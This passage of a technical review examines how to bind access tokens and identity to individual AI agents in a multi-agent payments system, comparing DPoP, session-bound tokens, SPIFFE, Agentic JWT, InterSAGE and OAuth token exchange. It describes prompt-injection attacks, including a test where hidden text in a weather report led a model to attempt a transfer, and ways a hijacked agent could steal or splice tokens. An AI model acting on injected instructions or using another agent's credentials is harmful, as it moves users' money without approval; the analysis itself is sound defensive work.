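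A session-bound token has a real advantage over DPoP when R has copied a proof. Krishnan and colleagues also say that a thief with a DPoP-bound token and its key can use the token from anywhere, while a thief with a session-bound token cannot. But this compares a thief who has the key with one who doesn't. T contains the hash of P's certificate and an instruction to require the proof, but nothing that identifies a particular connection. Somebody who stole P's private key could therefore open a new connection, derive a new value and sign it. The draft lists this among the remaining risks.

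The gain over ordinary certificate-bound tokens looks small when P connects directly to the payments server, because under either scheme a thief can complete the handshake only with the key. If the payments server is behind a proxy, it would at least receive a signature from P that it can check. But the proxy also has to pass on the connection's value, and Krishnan and colleagues warn that a compromised proxy could forge that value.

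They also argue that signing every request, as DPoP requires, will become a serious bottleneck as agent traffic grows. With 100 users and 50 requests for each, a DPoP client would sign 5,000 times and theirs would sign 100 times, once per token. They give no timings. An agent usually has to run a language model before it decides on a payment, so one more signature is unlikely to slow P noticeably, though it might matter to a server that handles requests from thousands of agents. The saving disappears if the client opens a new connection for each request.

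### A challenge for every request

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a specification and preprint by one author, has the server send the agent a random 128-bit challenge before each request. The challenge works once and expires after 30 seconds. The agent signs it together with the method, the path and a hash of the request's contents. The server checks the signature with the agent's public key, which it gets from a registry, and deletes the challenge.

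This prevents most of what R could do with a copied DPoP proof. R can't reuse the proof, because the server has deleted the challenge, and can't change the payee, because the signature covers the contents. Nobody can prepare signatures in advance without knowing the challenges. However, every payment requires an extra exchange of messages beforehand. DPoP's nonces need fewer extra messages, because a server can send the next nonce with its response to the previous request.

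The handshake can't be fully stateless, although Fernandez describes it that way. A server that accepts each challenge only once has to keep a record of which ones are outstanding, at least for 30 seconds, and a service spread over many machines would have to share that record among them. The same difficulty led Fett and colleagues to make single-use identifiers optional.

The preprint reports that the part of the system that scores a request's risk takes a median of 739 to 832 nanoseconds and handles up to 1.72 million requests a second. These figures don't include the signed handshake. Fernandez also ran a short test with a real language model, DeepSeek-R1:8B, in which text hidden in a weather report told the agent to transfer 9,999 to an attacker. The agent attempted the transfer both times it read the text. A blanket rule, rather than the handshake, blocked both attempts by giving every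 transfer from that class of account a risk score of 80, above the limit of 70. The same rule also blocked a legitimate transfer of 50.

### What formal analysis has found

Trying R's attacks one at a time can show that a protocol is broken, but it can't rule out other attacks. Researchers therefore build mathematical models of protocols and try to prove that no sequence of allowed steps leads to a theft.

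*An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (2019) analyzed FAPI, a stricter form of OAuth for services such as banking. FAPI combined several protections, including certificate-bound tokens and Token Binding, an earlier scheme that also tied tokens to TLS. The researchers added FAPI's various configurations to a detailed model of the web and defined security for each. While trying to prove that FAPI met these definitions, they found four severe, previously unreported attacks. An attacker could gain access to a user's bank account and bypass some of the protections, including Token Binding. The researchers proposed fixes and proved that the corrected protocol was secure in their model.

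This is good evidence that bound tokens can form part of a secure system. But adding binding to an existing system doesn't guarantee that the rest is secure. FAPI was meant to be strict enough for banking and still had four serious vulnerabilities. The proof doesn't cover DPoP, which came later and isn't in the model. Token Binding never caught on. It needed a TLS extension and met resistance in browsers, and according to Krishnan and colleagues, its supporters eventually abandoned it.

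There is much less evidence that the newer proposals for agents are secure. Fernandez used a program to check a two-agent model of the Agent Control Protocol, and it found no violations in about 4.3 billion distinct states. The properties it checked concern risk decisions, such as whether the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. They don't establish that R can't pass the handshake as P. Krishnan and colleagues argue for the security of their proposal one threat at a time, without a formal model.

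### Who can get the key to sign?

If R obtains P's private key along with T, every scheme described so far fails. R can make new DPoP proofs, complete the TLS handshake, bind a proof to its own connection and answer challenges, so the payments server will identify R as P.

The usual remedy is the kind of signing hardware that could have protected a key at Drift. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) bases its design for agents on this hardware. It starts from passkeys, which let people log in to websites with a key stored in their phone or laptop. A passkey normally requires a person to touch a sensor or look at a camera each time, so an agent can't use one by itself. Ganesan proposes a separate program, the authenticator, that keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs for the agent.

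The hardware would hold a different key for each agent and each service. The program that runs the agent, not the language model, would determine which service the agent had connected to, so if the model followed a malicious link, there would be no key for that address. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do, and would approve each high-risk action. The service would then issue a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP. It would also receive a rating of how well the key is protected, from level 0 for a key in ordinary software to level 3 for a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. A bank, for instance, could require level 2 before accepting payments.

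The design would stop a common kind of theft. In 2025, malicious versions of a software package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan judges from the incident reports that the malicious versions would have found nothing to collect if the keys had been held in hardware. Ganesan has not built the full system or measured its speed or usability, and leaves a formal proof for later.

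The hardware would still sign for R if R could send it a request, so Ganesan's authenticator would sign only for programs it had launched itself. Ganesan admits this check is weak on most desktop computers, where the operating system can't reliably prove which program made a request, and that an attacker with administrator rights would defeat it. The check also wouldn't distinguish R from P in Alice's case, because Ganesan counts a model-driven program and everything it starts as one agent.

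Krishnan and colleagues recommend an arrangement for agents that has a similar weakness. They put the private key in a sidecar, a small program that runs beside the agent and handles its connections. The agent holds the tokens and sends its requests through the sidecar, which adds the proof. This protects T if a hidden instruction makes P post it on a public website, because the people who find it there can't use the sidecar. But if O, R and P all share one sidecar, R can attach its copy of T to a request, and the sidecar will sign it and send the payments server a valid proof. The sidecar could refuse if it checked which agent was asking. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that it could apply its own rules before signing, but their protocol doesn't require this.

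Okutomi (2026) calls this failure "same-host wrong-Agent confusion" in *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity*, an individual Internet-Draft of 29 June. Okutomi assumes that an attacker may run another agent on the same machine, and says that neither DPoP nor certificate-bound tokens meet the draft's requirements by themselves. In this draft, a server should accept an agent only if the permission it presents, its proof of possession, the live connection and the server's own policy are all present and refer to the same interaction, down to the particular agent and task.

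Okutomi also keeps the key that secures the connection separate from the key that identifies the agent. In Alice's case, the sidecar could hold the connection key, and P would sign its own requests with its identity key. R could still send T through the sidecar, but it couldn't sign as P without access to P's identity key. The draft sets rules for accepting agents but doesn't specify message formats, so two companies that followed it would still need a more detailed agreement before their systems could work together.

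## What counts as one agent when several share a process or a model?

The login server can bind T to P only if P has something that R lacks. The two share a program and a client registration, and they may also use the same language model. P differs from R mostly in its instructions, its tools and the text it has read so far. The firm has to decide which of these differences P's key should stand for, and then keep that key away from R.

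Knowing which model is running isn't enough to decide what counts as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues separate a model's identity, which lies in its weights and training, from an agent's identity, which lies in its system prompt (its standing instructions), tools and credentials. Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity, however differently they behave. Even if the payments server knew for certain which model had produced a request, it couldn't tell from that whether P or R had sent it.

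In practice, "P" could refer to any of five things:

| What "P" refers to | Who vouches for it | What changes it | Does it separate R from P in one program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OAuth client | The login server, which authenticates the registered application | A new registration | Only if P has its own registration and R can't use P's login |
| A running instance, meaning one copy of P from start to stop | Whoever registers the key that the copy generates | A restart | Only if R can't use that copy's key |
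| An attested workload, meaning a process with known properties | A service that inspects the process | A new program image, account or machine | No |
| Code and configuration | Whoever computes a checksum over them | Almost any edit | Yes, unless R can report P's checksum |
| A task session, such as P's work on November's invoices | The program that opened the session | The end of the task | Only in the program's own records |

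Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. The others have agents use shared keys or credentials that belong to people.

A task session is the narrowest of the five identities, and the only one that would separate two jobs the same P does for Alice and for her colleague Bob. But a server outside the program can't observe where one session ends and another begins, so it also needs one of the other identities. Okutomi's draft therefore requires both the agent and the task to match.

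### Attested workloads

SPIFFE is a set of standards for naming running programs, and SPIRE is the main software that implements it. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for instance `spiffe://firm.example/payments`. A program gets its name as follows, in Otsuka and colleagues' account:

1. An administrator registers the conditions for a name. For P, these might be a particular operating-system account and a particular container image, the packaged copy of the program.
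2. A SPIRE helper runs on each machine. When a process asks for an identity, the helper looks up the process's account, image and cloud details and compares them with the registered conditions.
3. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token containing the name.

This works well if the firm runs R and P as separate processes under separate accounts, because SPIRE will then give R only R's identity. If both run inside the invoice assistant, SPIRE finds the same account and image whichever agent makes the request, so it issues the same name. That name correctly identifies the invoice assistant, but the payments server can't use it to distinguish P from R.

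AIMS, an individual draft submitted to the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE), proposes that agents should count as workloads. It combines SPIFFE certificates with signed proofs that stay with each request as it passes through any intermediaries. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft in April 2026, its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". The underlying approach is more mature than the draft, as the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

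Otsuka and colleagues' main objection is that attestation identifies the container, not its content. Somebody could replace P's instructions while P was running, and SPIRE would keep issuing P the same certificate.

### An identity computed from the prompt

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposed identifying an agent by its content instead. The preprint addresses the same problem Alice has, where agents share one client identifier and its credentials, and aims to give each agent its own identity even within a single process. Goswami developed the design into an individual Internet-Draft, *Secure Intent Protocol* (2026), which was revised in June and is due to expire on 29 December. Goswami has also applied for a US patent on the mechanisms, which may matter to anyone who wants to adopt them.

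The identity is a checksum: a SHA-256 hash of the agent's name, its system prompt, its tools and settings such as the model's name. P and R have different prompts and tools, so they have different checksums. A client library, which Goswami calls a shim, runs inside the application and handles the rest:

1. When the firm deploys the invoice assistant, the library sends P's configuration and public key to the login server. The login server recomputes the checksum and stores it with the key.
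2. When P wants to make a payment, the library works out which agent is running and computes its checksum again from its current configuration.
3. The library asks for a token using a new kind of OAuth grant, `agent_checksum`. The request contains P's name, the checksum and the permissions that P wants. The library also has to authenticate itself, for example with an ordinary token for the whole application.
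4. The login server compares the checksum with the latest one registered for P. If the firm has switched on workflow checks, which are off by default, it also confirms that P may perform this step and that the required earlier steps are complete.
5. The login server issues a token that contains P's registered public key and should last about five minutes.

Decoded and simplified, P's token would look like this:

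```
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "payments-server",
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "create-payments",
  "iat": "10:00:00",
  "exp": "10:05:00",
  "jti": "t-92c7",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "P's public key" },
  "intent": {
    "workflow_id": "settle-invoices",
    "workflow_step": "pay",
    "executed_by": "payments-agent",
    "delegation_chain": "5c1e...",
    "step_sequence_hash": "09ab..."
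  },
  "agent_proof": {
    "agent_checksum": "sha256:7d2f...",
    "registration_id": "reg-payments-agent-1"
  }
}
```

The subject was Alice in T but is now P, and none of the required fields identifies the user. The payments server could determine that P was paying, but not whose money to move, unless the login server added a field identifying the user.

The draft also requires the field with P's key but doesn't require the payments server to use it. It labels the token "Bearer" and only recommends that servers demand proof of possession. A server that followed the draft could therefore accept a copy of this token from R, as it could with the original T.

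The `delegation_chain` field, which Goswami calls the delegation assertion, records which agents passed the task along. The 2025 version listed their names. The 2026 version contains a shortened hash of the names, so the payments server can check it only if it already knows which chain to expect. The login server's signature prevents anyone from altering the hash later, but the library's request supplies the names and the list of completed steps, including any that required Alice's approval. If the library wrongly reported that she had approved, the login server could catch the error only if it kept its own record, which the draft recommends for delegation chains.

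### What the checksum detects

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice that R reads. R's checksum stays the same, because it covers R's standing instructions and not the documents R opens later. P's checksum also stays the same when P reads R's report.

Prompt templates are a harder case in between. Developers usually write a prompt with gaps, such as "Pay {amount} to {supplier}", which the program fills in at runtime. The checksum covers the template. Goswami admits that a legitimate value in a gap is difficult to distinguish from an injected instruction. The design relies on rules about what each gap may contain, and Goswami had not yet tested these rules across a range of real situations. A rule might work for an amount, which should be a number, but it is hard to see what rule would work for a free-text report from R.

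Harmless edits can change the checksum. The library ignores differences in spacing and line endings, but if a developer changes "bill" to "invoice" in P's prompt, P has to register again before it can get another token. Goswami suggests automating re-registration whenever the firm deploys a new version, but the login server accepts only the latest registration, so any copy of P still running the old prompt would be refused a token. The draft classes the resulting error as critical and a possible sign of tampering or impersonation, but a security team that sees it after every rewording will probably learn to ignore it.

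By default, the checksum covers a tool's name, description and inputs but not its code, so some harmful edits go undetected. For example, somebody could rewrite P's payment tool to send every payment to one account, and P would keep its identity. Developers can include the tool's source code in the checksum, but then they must register again whenever the logic changes.

The biggest limitation is that the login server never inspects P. It compares the checksum it receives with the one on file, so a match proves only that the sender knew the right value. That value isn't secret, since every token P receives contains it. The design also requires the application's own credentials, which stops outsiders but not R, because R is inside the application.

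The draft also tells the login server to refuse a registration whose checksum already exists, to prevent impersonation. But the checksum includes the agent's name, so an exact copy of P registered as "payments-agent-2" would have a different checksum and pass this test.

### Can R reach P's key?

The library identifies the running agent by inspecting the call stack, the program's record of which functions are in progress. If a token request comes from P's code, the stack contains a function or class that the library associated with P at startup. Goswami says this evidence cannot be forged and prevents agents in one process from impersonating each other.

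That claim is too strong, but how much this matters depends on what R can do. R's only tool opens invoices. A hidden instruction can change what R writes, but R's text can't change the library. If R asked for a payment, the library would find R on the stack and request a token in R's name, and the login server could refuse it. This protection is useful, but any program that tracks which agent is calling could provide it without a checksum.

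It fails if R can run code, as many coding agents can, or if a malicious invoice exploits a bug in the software that opens it. Goswami's prototype is in Python, where code can normally read and replace most of what other code in the same process uses. R could call P's function directly, which would put P on the stack. R could also replace the stack check or copy P's key from memory. Goswami lists modifying an agent at runtime, through a debugger or injected code, among the threats.

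Suppose R can run code but can't get P's private key. R takes the application's token from memory, adds P's name and checksum, and requests a payments token from the login server. The request succeeds, so the checksum has provided almost no protection. But the login server binds the new token to the public key in P's registration, not to one supplied in the request, so R can't use it at a payments server that requires proof of holding the private key.

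R would gain more from the administrator's token that the prototype uses for registration, because it could register a slightly edited version of P with R's own key. The login server would treat this as P's latest version, issue payments tokens bound to R's key, and reject the real P. A firm should therefore keep the administrator's token out of the running application.

So the design depends on a library that R can't tamper with. Goswami calls the library tamper-proof and has it send a checksum of its own code with each request, but an altered library could send the checksum of the genuine one. A stronger option in the 2025 paper uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can prove to outsiders what code it has loaded. That would help against somebody who replaced the library on disk, but it wouldn't separate R from P if both ran inside the same protected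 area.

### The prototype

Goswami tested the design on a group of agents that find and fix vulnerable software packages. A supervisor directs a planner, a classifier and a patcher, and only the patcher needs permission to change code. Goswami defined twelve threats, including stolen tokens, impersonation and skipped approvals, and compared the new tokens with ordinary tokens for the whole application.

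The paper reports that the prototype blocked 100% of threat requests. It gives the added delay as under a millisecond in one place and under two milliseconds in another. It doesn't give the number of requests or the results for each threat, and leaves the full evaluation to a later journal article. Goswami's 2026 draft refers readers to a companion paper for the experiments and adds one measurement, that issuing a token takes about 4.3% longer than in standard OAuth.

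The baseline was also easy to beat, because ordinary application-wide tokens don't distinguish between agents. A more informative test would have compared the design with four separately registered clients, each with its own key and DPoP, to see whether the checksum adds anything to separate keys.

### Four facts about one agent

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, proposed in August to record several facts about an agent separately. A central registry signs an identity card that contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the most it may ever do. The card also ties the agent to four facts:

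| Fact | Who controls it | What the registry does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, through a signing key | Checks that the developer has enrolled |
| Code package | The system that builds the software | Compares a hash of the package |
| Operator | The person who deploys the agent | Verifies that person's login, for example with Google |
| Context, such as customer, environment and region | The platform that runs the agent | Records it |

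Unlike with a single checksum, somebody who steals one party's credentials can't change the rest. For example, a thief with the operator's login could not pass off different code as the developer's. Zou and colleagues say that each of the four carries its own verifiable signature, but this seems overstated for context, which the registry only records. The registry checks the code when it issues the card, so the card doesn't prove what the agent is running a week later.

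These facts don't separate R from P, because both came from the same developer in the same package, and the same person deployed them in the same place. Zou and colleagues derive an agent's identifier from its developer, package and context, so the firm would have to package R and P separately or add something to the identifier. After that, the differences that matter would be their keys and permissions.

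InterSAGE protects P's key better than Agentic JWT does. A trusted program, which Zou and colleagues call the kernel, holds the private keys and signs for the agents. An agent can request a signature but never receives the key. The protection ranges from storing the keys in a file that only one operating-system account can read to storing them in a trusted execution environment.

However, agents on the same machine share one kernel, so the kernel has to identify which agent is making a request. Zou and colleagues' security argument assumes that the kernel never signs without authorization. If the kernel relies on the operating system to identify callers, then O, R and P in one process count as a single caller, and the kernel will sign for R just as a shared sidecar would. The paper describes an architecture and leaves proofs and measurements to later publications, so there is no test of how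 the kernel would handle this case.

### Copies, restarts and short-lived subagents

At the end of the month, the firm might run three copies of P with the same instructions and permissions. Which copy uses T matters if one is working for Alice and another for Bob, because T permits payments from Alice's account and Bob's copy should not be able to make them. It also matters if a supplier has deceived one copy and the firm wants to shut down only that one.

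Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a container image, a set of model weights or a key, and that no cryptographic test will distinguish the copies. Each running copy of an agent therefore needs its own key, generated after it starts, preferably in hardware that the key can't be extracted from. SPIRE suits this fairly well because every copy that meets the registered conditions can get a certificate without separate enrolment.

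Agentic JWT handles copies badly. Three copies of P with the same name and configuration have the same checksum, and the draft's rule against duplicates lets only one of them register a key. The copies would have to share that key or take different names. If P loses its private key in a restart and tries to register a new one without changing its configuration, the rule, taken literally, also prevents this.

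Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) made nearly the opposite choice in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*. They compute an agent's identifier from its public key, its provider's web domain and a timestamp. A developer could therefore rewrite P's whole prompt without changing its identifier. But if P generated a new key after a restart, it would count as a new agent, and the firm would have to link the old and new identifiers in its records.

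InterSAGE avoids both problems by separating an agent's identity from its key. When P changes keys, the registry revokes the old card and issues another with the same four facts. P keeps its identity, but its open sessions end.

Short-lived subagents are harder. O might create a new subagent for each invoice and discard it after twenty seconds. Goswami justifies the protocol partly by citing agents that create subagents and workflows on the fly, but the protocol requires the firm to register every agent before it can get a token. O could fill in a registered template, but it couldn't write a new kind of subagent and immediately get credentials for it. Under InterSAGE, O can request a child identity from the kernel, with a fresh key and an expiry no later than O's own. This suits orchestrators, although the registry has to issue a card each time. SPIRE would give the new subagent its own identity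 only if it ran as a separate process.

### Where the boundary has to be

Each scheme separates R from P only if something outside the two agents keeps them apart:

- **Separate OAuth clients** need separate storage for their logins. If R can read P's login, it can request tokens as P.
- **SPIFFE and WIMSE** need a boundary that the attesting service can observe, such as a different operating-system account or container image.
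- **Agentic JWT** can work inside one process as long as no agent there can run code of its own. Otherwise, P's key and the library's code have to be in a process that R can't alter.
- **InterSAGE** needs a kernel outside the agents' processes and a reliable way for it to identify each caller, which in practice probably also means a process for each agent.
- **Identifiers computed from a key** need whatever boundary protects the key.

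The simplest arrangement for Alice's firm is probably to run P in its own process under its own operating-system account. SPIRE could then distinguish P from R, and P could keep its key where R's account can't access it. The firm wouldn't need a second language model, because P can keep sending its text to the same model service without including T or the key.

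## How can an orchestrator delegate without handing over its own token?

Suppose Alice's firm now runs O, R and P as separate processes, each with a key that the others can't use. When Alice approves the November job, the login server gives O a token, G, which permits reading invoices and making payments but works only with O's key. P needs its own token because it can't use G without O's key, and sharing that key would make O and P indistinguishable.

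*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) standardised token exchange. A program sends the authorization server a token it already has and asks for a different one, for instance one with fewer permissions or one for somebody else to use.

### Exchanging G for T

P first needs a credential that identifies it, such as the signed token that SPIRE can issue to a process. With DPoP added, the exchange could go like this:

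1. P signs a DPoP proof addressed to the login server and gives it to O, along with its credential.
2. O logs in to the login server as the invoice assistant and sends the request below.
3. The login server validates G, P's credential and the proof, and checks whether the firm's rules let P act for Alice.
4. The login server returns T to O, which passes it to P. O can't use T itself because it doesn't have P's key.

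| Part of the request | Value | What it tells the login server |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | G | whose authority the new token should carry |
| `actor_token` | P's credential | who will use that authority |
| `audience` | the payments server | where P will use it |
| `scope` | create-payments | which operations P needs |
| `authorization_details` | at most 500 euros per payment | finer limits on those operations |
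| DPoP proof | signed by P | which key to put in the new token |

Of these, Jones and colleagues require only the subject token. The 500-euro limit and the DPoP proof come from other standards that the firm can combine with this one.

The exchange changes most of the token's fields, which the standards call claims:

| Claim | G, before | T, after |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | alice | alice |
| `aud` | the document archive and the payments server | the payments server |
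| `scope` | read-invoices, create-payments | create-payments |
| `authorization_details` | none | at most 500 euros per payment |
| `exp` | 11:00:00 | 10:10:00 |
| `cnf` | O's key, `oM7a...` | P's key, `pX4k...` |
| `act` | orchestrator | payments-agent, with orchestrator nested inside |
| `may_act` | payments-agent | none |

The subject is still Alice, because P will be spending her money. The `act` claim, short for actor, names the agent that is using her authority. Each hand-off wraps the previous entry in a new one, so in T it looks like this:

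```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
}
```

The outermost entry is the current actor, and the innermost is the first agent that acted for Alice.

The `may_act` claim concerns the next hand-off. The login server put it in G to record that P may become an actor for Alice. When the exchange request arrives, the server can compare the claim with P's credential. The claim identifies one party and doesn't specify what that party may do.

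### Delegation and impersonation

If O leaves out P's credential, the login server can still issue a token, but it won't have an `act` claim. This is impersonation rather than delegation, because the token identifies only Alice to the payments server. Even when O sends both tokens, Jones and colleagues let the login server decide whether the new one names both parties.

An impersonation token can still be a bound token. If the login server put P's key in T but not P's name, R couldn't use T, but the payments server's log would show Alice making every payment. The earlier token had the opposite problem, since it contained P's name but anybody could present it. To identify which agent is paying, the payments server needs both P's name and P's key in the token.

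P could also bypass the exchange and request a token with itself as the subject. DataRobot, which sells software for building agents, warns against this shortcut in *Delegation chains, the confused deputy, and the protocols you actually deploy*. The token doesn't identify who started the request, so the server applies the agent's own permissions, which are usually broader than the task needs. If P also works for Alice's colleague Bob, those permissions might cover Bob's account too.

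### Must the two tokens belong together?

Jones and colleagues require the login server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that both come from the same delegation. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chiradeep Chhaya, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from two AI models, and doesn't report testing the attack on a running server.

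In one version, suppose R copies G and P's credential from a log, and can log in as the invoice assistant. R sends both tokens to the login server with a DPoP proof signed by its own key. DPoP binds the new token to whatever key signed the proof, and the token exchange standard doesn't require that key to be P's. Since both tokens are valid, the login server could issue a token that names P but works only with R's key. R could then pay with it, and the payment would be logged as P's. The `may_act` claim wouldn't prevent this, because it names P and the credential is P's.

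In the second version, suppose an attacker controls both O and Q, a payments agent that belongs to Bob's department and has a limit of 5,000 euros per payment. Q logs in normally and gives O its credential, so nobody copies one. O presents the credential with Alice's token, and the login server issues a token that lets Q pay from Alice's account, although nobody approved Q to act for her. Chhaya calls the resulting chain fabricated, which fits the first version, because P never took part. In the second version, the record is accurate because O did pass Alice's authority to Q, and the mistake was to allow that hand-off.

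Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, replied on the OAuth working group's mailing list that no single rule would suit every system and that each issuer should judge the risk of an exchange. Lombardo also disputed the precedent Chhaya had cited, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's login service, because its causes were unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to. In March 2026, Chhaya conceded that the precedent was weaker than first claimed and agreed that issuers should decide the complex cases. But Chhaya argued that developers can't judge a risk they have never heard of, and asked that the specifications at least name these attacks, which seems a modest request. Chhaya also believes that no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of delegation chains, but offers no survey to support this.

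A stricter use of `may_act` would stop Q if the login server always included the claim and enforced it. But an orchestrator often doesn't know at the start which subagents it will need. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a draft about agents that act for users, raised this problem in the same discussion and suggested requesting a token from the issuer each time a need arises. O would request a token meant for one subagent. The login server would apply the firm's rules, or ask Alice, and then name that subagent as the token's audience. It would later exchange the token only if the audience matched the name in the actor's credential.

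Chhaya thinks this is the right basis but lists several ways it could fail. If the login server doesn't check O's choice, O can ask for a token meant for Q. The names may also differ when one agent runs as many copies. For example, the token may be for "agent-x-service" while the copy's credential names "agent-x-instance-47". Matching names also doesn't stop R from using its copy of P's credential. To prevent that, the login server has to make the presenter prove that it holds P's key.

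### Can a server rely on the earlier entries?

Jones and colleagues tell servers to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the payments server shouldn't accept T because O appears in the chain, or reject it because R does.

This restriction is sensible because the nested entries are weak evidence. The login server copies them from G into T and signs T as a whole, but no earlier agent signs its own entry. A server that trusts the entries therefore trusts the last issuer and whatever that issuer accepted from others.

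Chhaya expects people to rely on the entries anyway. Auditors use them to assign responsibility, and compliance staff may use them to check whether a human approved an action. Some systems also count the hand-offs when deciding how far to trust a request. A false entry could therefore cause harm even if no server used it to grant access. The rule doesn't prevent splicing either, since a server is supposed to consider Alice as the subject and Q as the current actor.

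### Must the new token be narrower?

O asked for less authority than G carried, but the standard didn't require it to. A client can leave out the scope, and the issuer decides what to grant. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but they don't require the new token's permissions to fall within the old one's. In Alice's case, a login server that doesn't enforce this limit could give P a token for reading invoices and making payments, or even for something that G never permitted.

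Requesting one token for several servers can also give an agent more access than it needs. Suppose O requests a token with the scopes "read" and "write" for both the archive and the payments server. Jones and colleagues interpret this as a request for every scope at every server, so a subagent that needed to read from the archive and write to the payments server could also write to the archive.

The new token may also last longer than the old one. In the standard's example of delegation, a client exchanges a token with 50 seconds left for one that lasts an hour and has the same scope. If the login server accepted the new token in a later exchange, an agent could keep exchanging tokens, and authority that Alice gave for an hour might never expire.

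After an exchange, T no longer depends on G. If Alice withdraws her approval at 10:02 and the login server cancels G, P can keep paying until 10:10 unless the firm can also cancel T. Chhaya points out that refresh tokens could make this worse, because an agent can refresh its access without presenting the subject and actor tokens again. Jones and colleagues allow issuers to provide a refresh token in this situation, but expect that they typically won't.

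The firm can close most of these gaps without a new standard. Its login server could require P's credential in every exchange, check it against a list of permitted hand-offs, and refuse to widen a scope or extend an expiry. It could also require the DPoP proof and P's credential to use the same key. But another firm's server may follow different rules, and a payments server that receives a token from each can't determine which rules were applied.

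### A common profile for actors

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft dated 30 April and due to expire on 1 November, proposes a consistent way to use `act`. McGuinness observes that many systems infer the acting party from the client identifier, which fails when one registration covers several agents, as the invoice assistant's does. In the profile, `sub` always identifies the principal whose authority an agent is using, and the outermost `act` identifies the agent. Each actor entry must name the context in which its identifier has meaning, since two organisations may both have a "payments-agent". An optional label, such as `ai_agent`, gives the kind of actor.

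Under the profile, if a token names P as its current actor and contains a key, that key must be P's. This rules out the token that named P but worked with R's key. To deal with Q, the profile requires the login server to confirm that a new actor may act for the subject before adding it to the chain. The firm still has to decide which actors to allow, and McGuinness leaves the rules for reducing scope to each organisation. The payments server doesn't always have to check whether P may act for Alice, though McGuinness recommends the check where security matters.

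In an exchange, either the presenter stays the same and proves that it still has the key in the old token, or the new token gets a new presenter, which is called a rebind. O's exchange of G for T is a rebind, and P must have a credential that identifies P directly as its subject. T wouldn't qualify, because its subject is Alice. O therefore can't give a new subagent authority until something else, such as SPIRE, has given the subagent an identity.

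In a rebind, the login server checks P's proof and doesn't demand proof from O merely because G contains O's key. Otherwise P couldn't exchange a token that O had passed to it. The key in G therefore protects G less well at the login server than at the payments server. If R obtained a copy of G, it could request a payments token in its own name, using its own credential and key. The login server would have to refuse on the grounds that R isn't allowed to act for Alice, and a firm with loose rules might let the request through.

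The profile also bars an issuer from editing or dropping earlier actors' entries in the record, and requires it to reject a chain longer than the issuer allows. McGuinness recommends allowing at least four actors for work that crosses organisations. But anyone relying on the record still has to trust the latest issuer, and the profile has no standard way to keep the keys of earlier actors.

### Evidence about earlier agents

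Several other drafts from 2026 propose ways to make the record more reliable. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposes signed receipts that record which issuer added each actor. A receipt would help an auditor trace O's entry to the login server that added it, but it wouldn't help if that server had knowingly added a false entry.

*OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, July 2026) addresses this by having the agents sign as well. Before the login server issues T, P signs a statement that it is taking part and that the token is for the payments server. The login server checks the statement and puts it in T, with a hash linking it to any earlier statements. The login server can't issue T for a different server without contradicting what P signed. R couldn't produce this statement from a copied credential, but Q could, because Q took part willingly.

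These statements don't give an agent any authority, and they don't cover individual operations or amounts. They also work only if servers require them, because an issuer could otherwise invent P's involvement and leave the statements out. Each server would need a trusted way to find the public key of every agent whose statement it relies on, and there are usually many more agents than issuers.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six alternatives that differ in how much of the chain they disclose and how strongly a server can verify it. By McGuinness's account, agents sign their steps in this design too, but the login server keeps the signatures and puts only a short summary in the token, which keeps the token smaller. The payments server can check that the summary is consistent, but an investigator can get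 P's signature only if the login server has kept it.

`act` also records only who the earlier agents were, not what each was allowed to do. If O gave P a limit of 500 euros and P gave another agent a limit of 50, the chain would show only the agents' names. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of records that would include the constraints at each step.

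OpenID Connect for Agents, a 2025 proposal to extend the login standard OpenID Connect, has a similar list. Chhaya explains that each step's intended recipient must match the subject of the next step. If O's step was meant for P but Q took the next one, a server could detect the mismatch. As with Dissanayaka's suggestion, this doesn't help if O can get the issuer to name Q.

None of these drafts is a standard. McGuinness acknowledges that they overlap and leaves the working group to decide whether to combine them. For Alice's firm, they matter less than checking who is acting now. A perfect record of past hand-offs wouldn't stop R from using a token that worked with R's key, but it would help the firm work out how R got the token.

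| Mechanism | What it establishes | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Key in `cnf`, with a fresh proof | that the sender holds the right key | the login server for the key, the sender for the proof |
| Outermost `act` | the name of the agent acting now | the login server |
| Nested `act` | which agents acted earlier | the latest issuer |
| McGuinness's receipts | which issuer added each earlier agent | each of those issuers |
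| McGuinness's hop proofs | that each agent took part, and for which server | each agent |
| `may_act` | who may receive the authority next | the login server |
| `scope`, `aud`, `authorization_details` | what the token permits, and where | the login server |

### Transaction tokens

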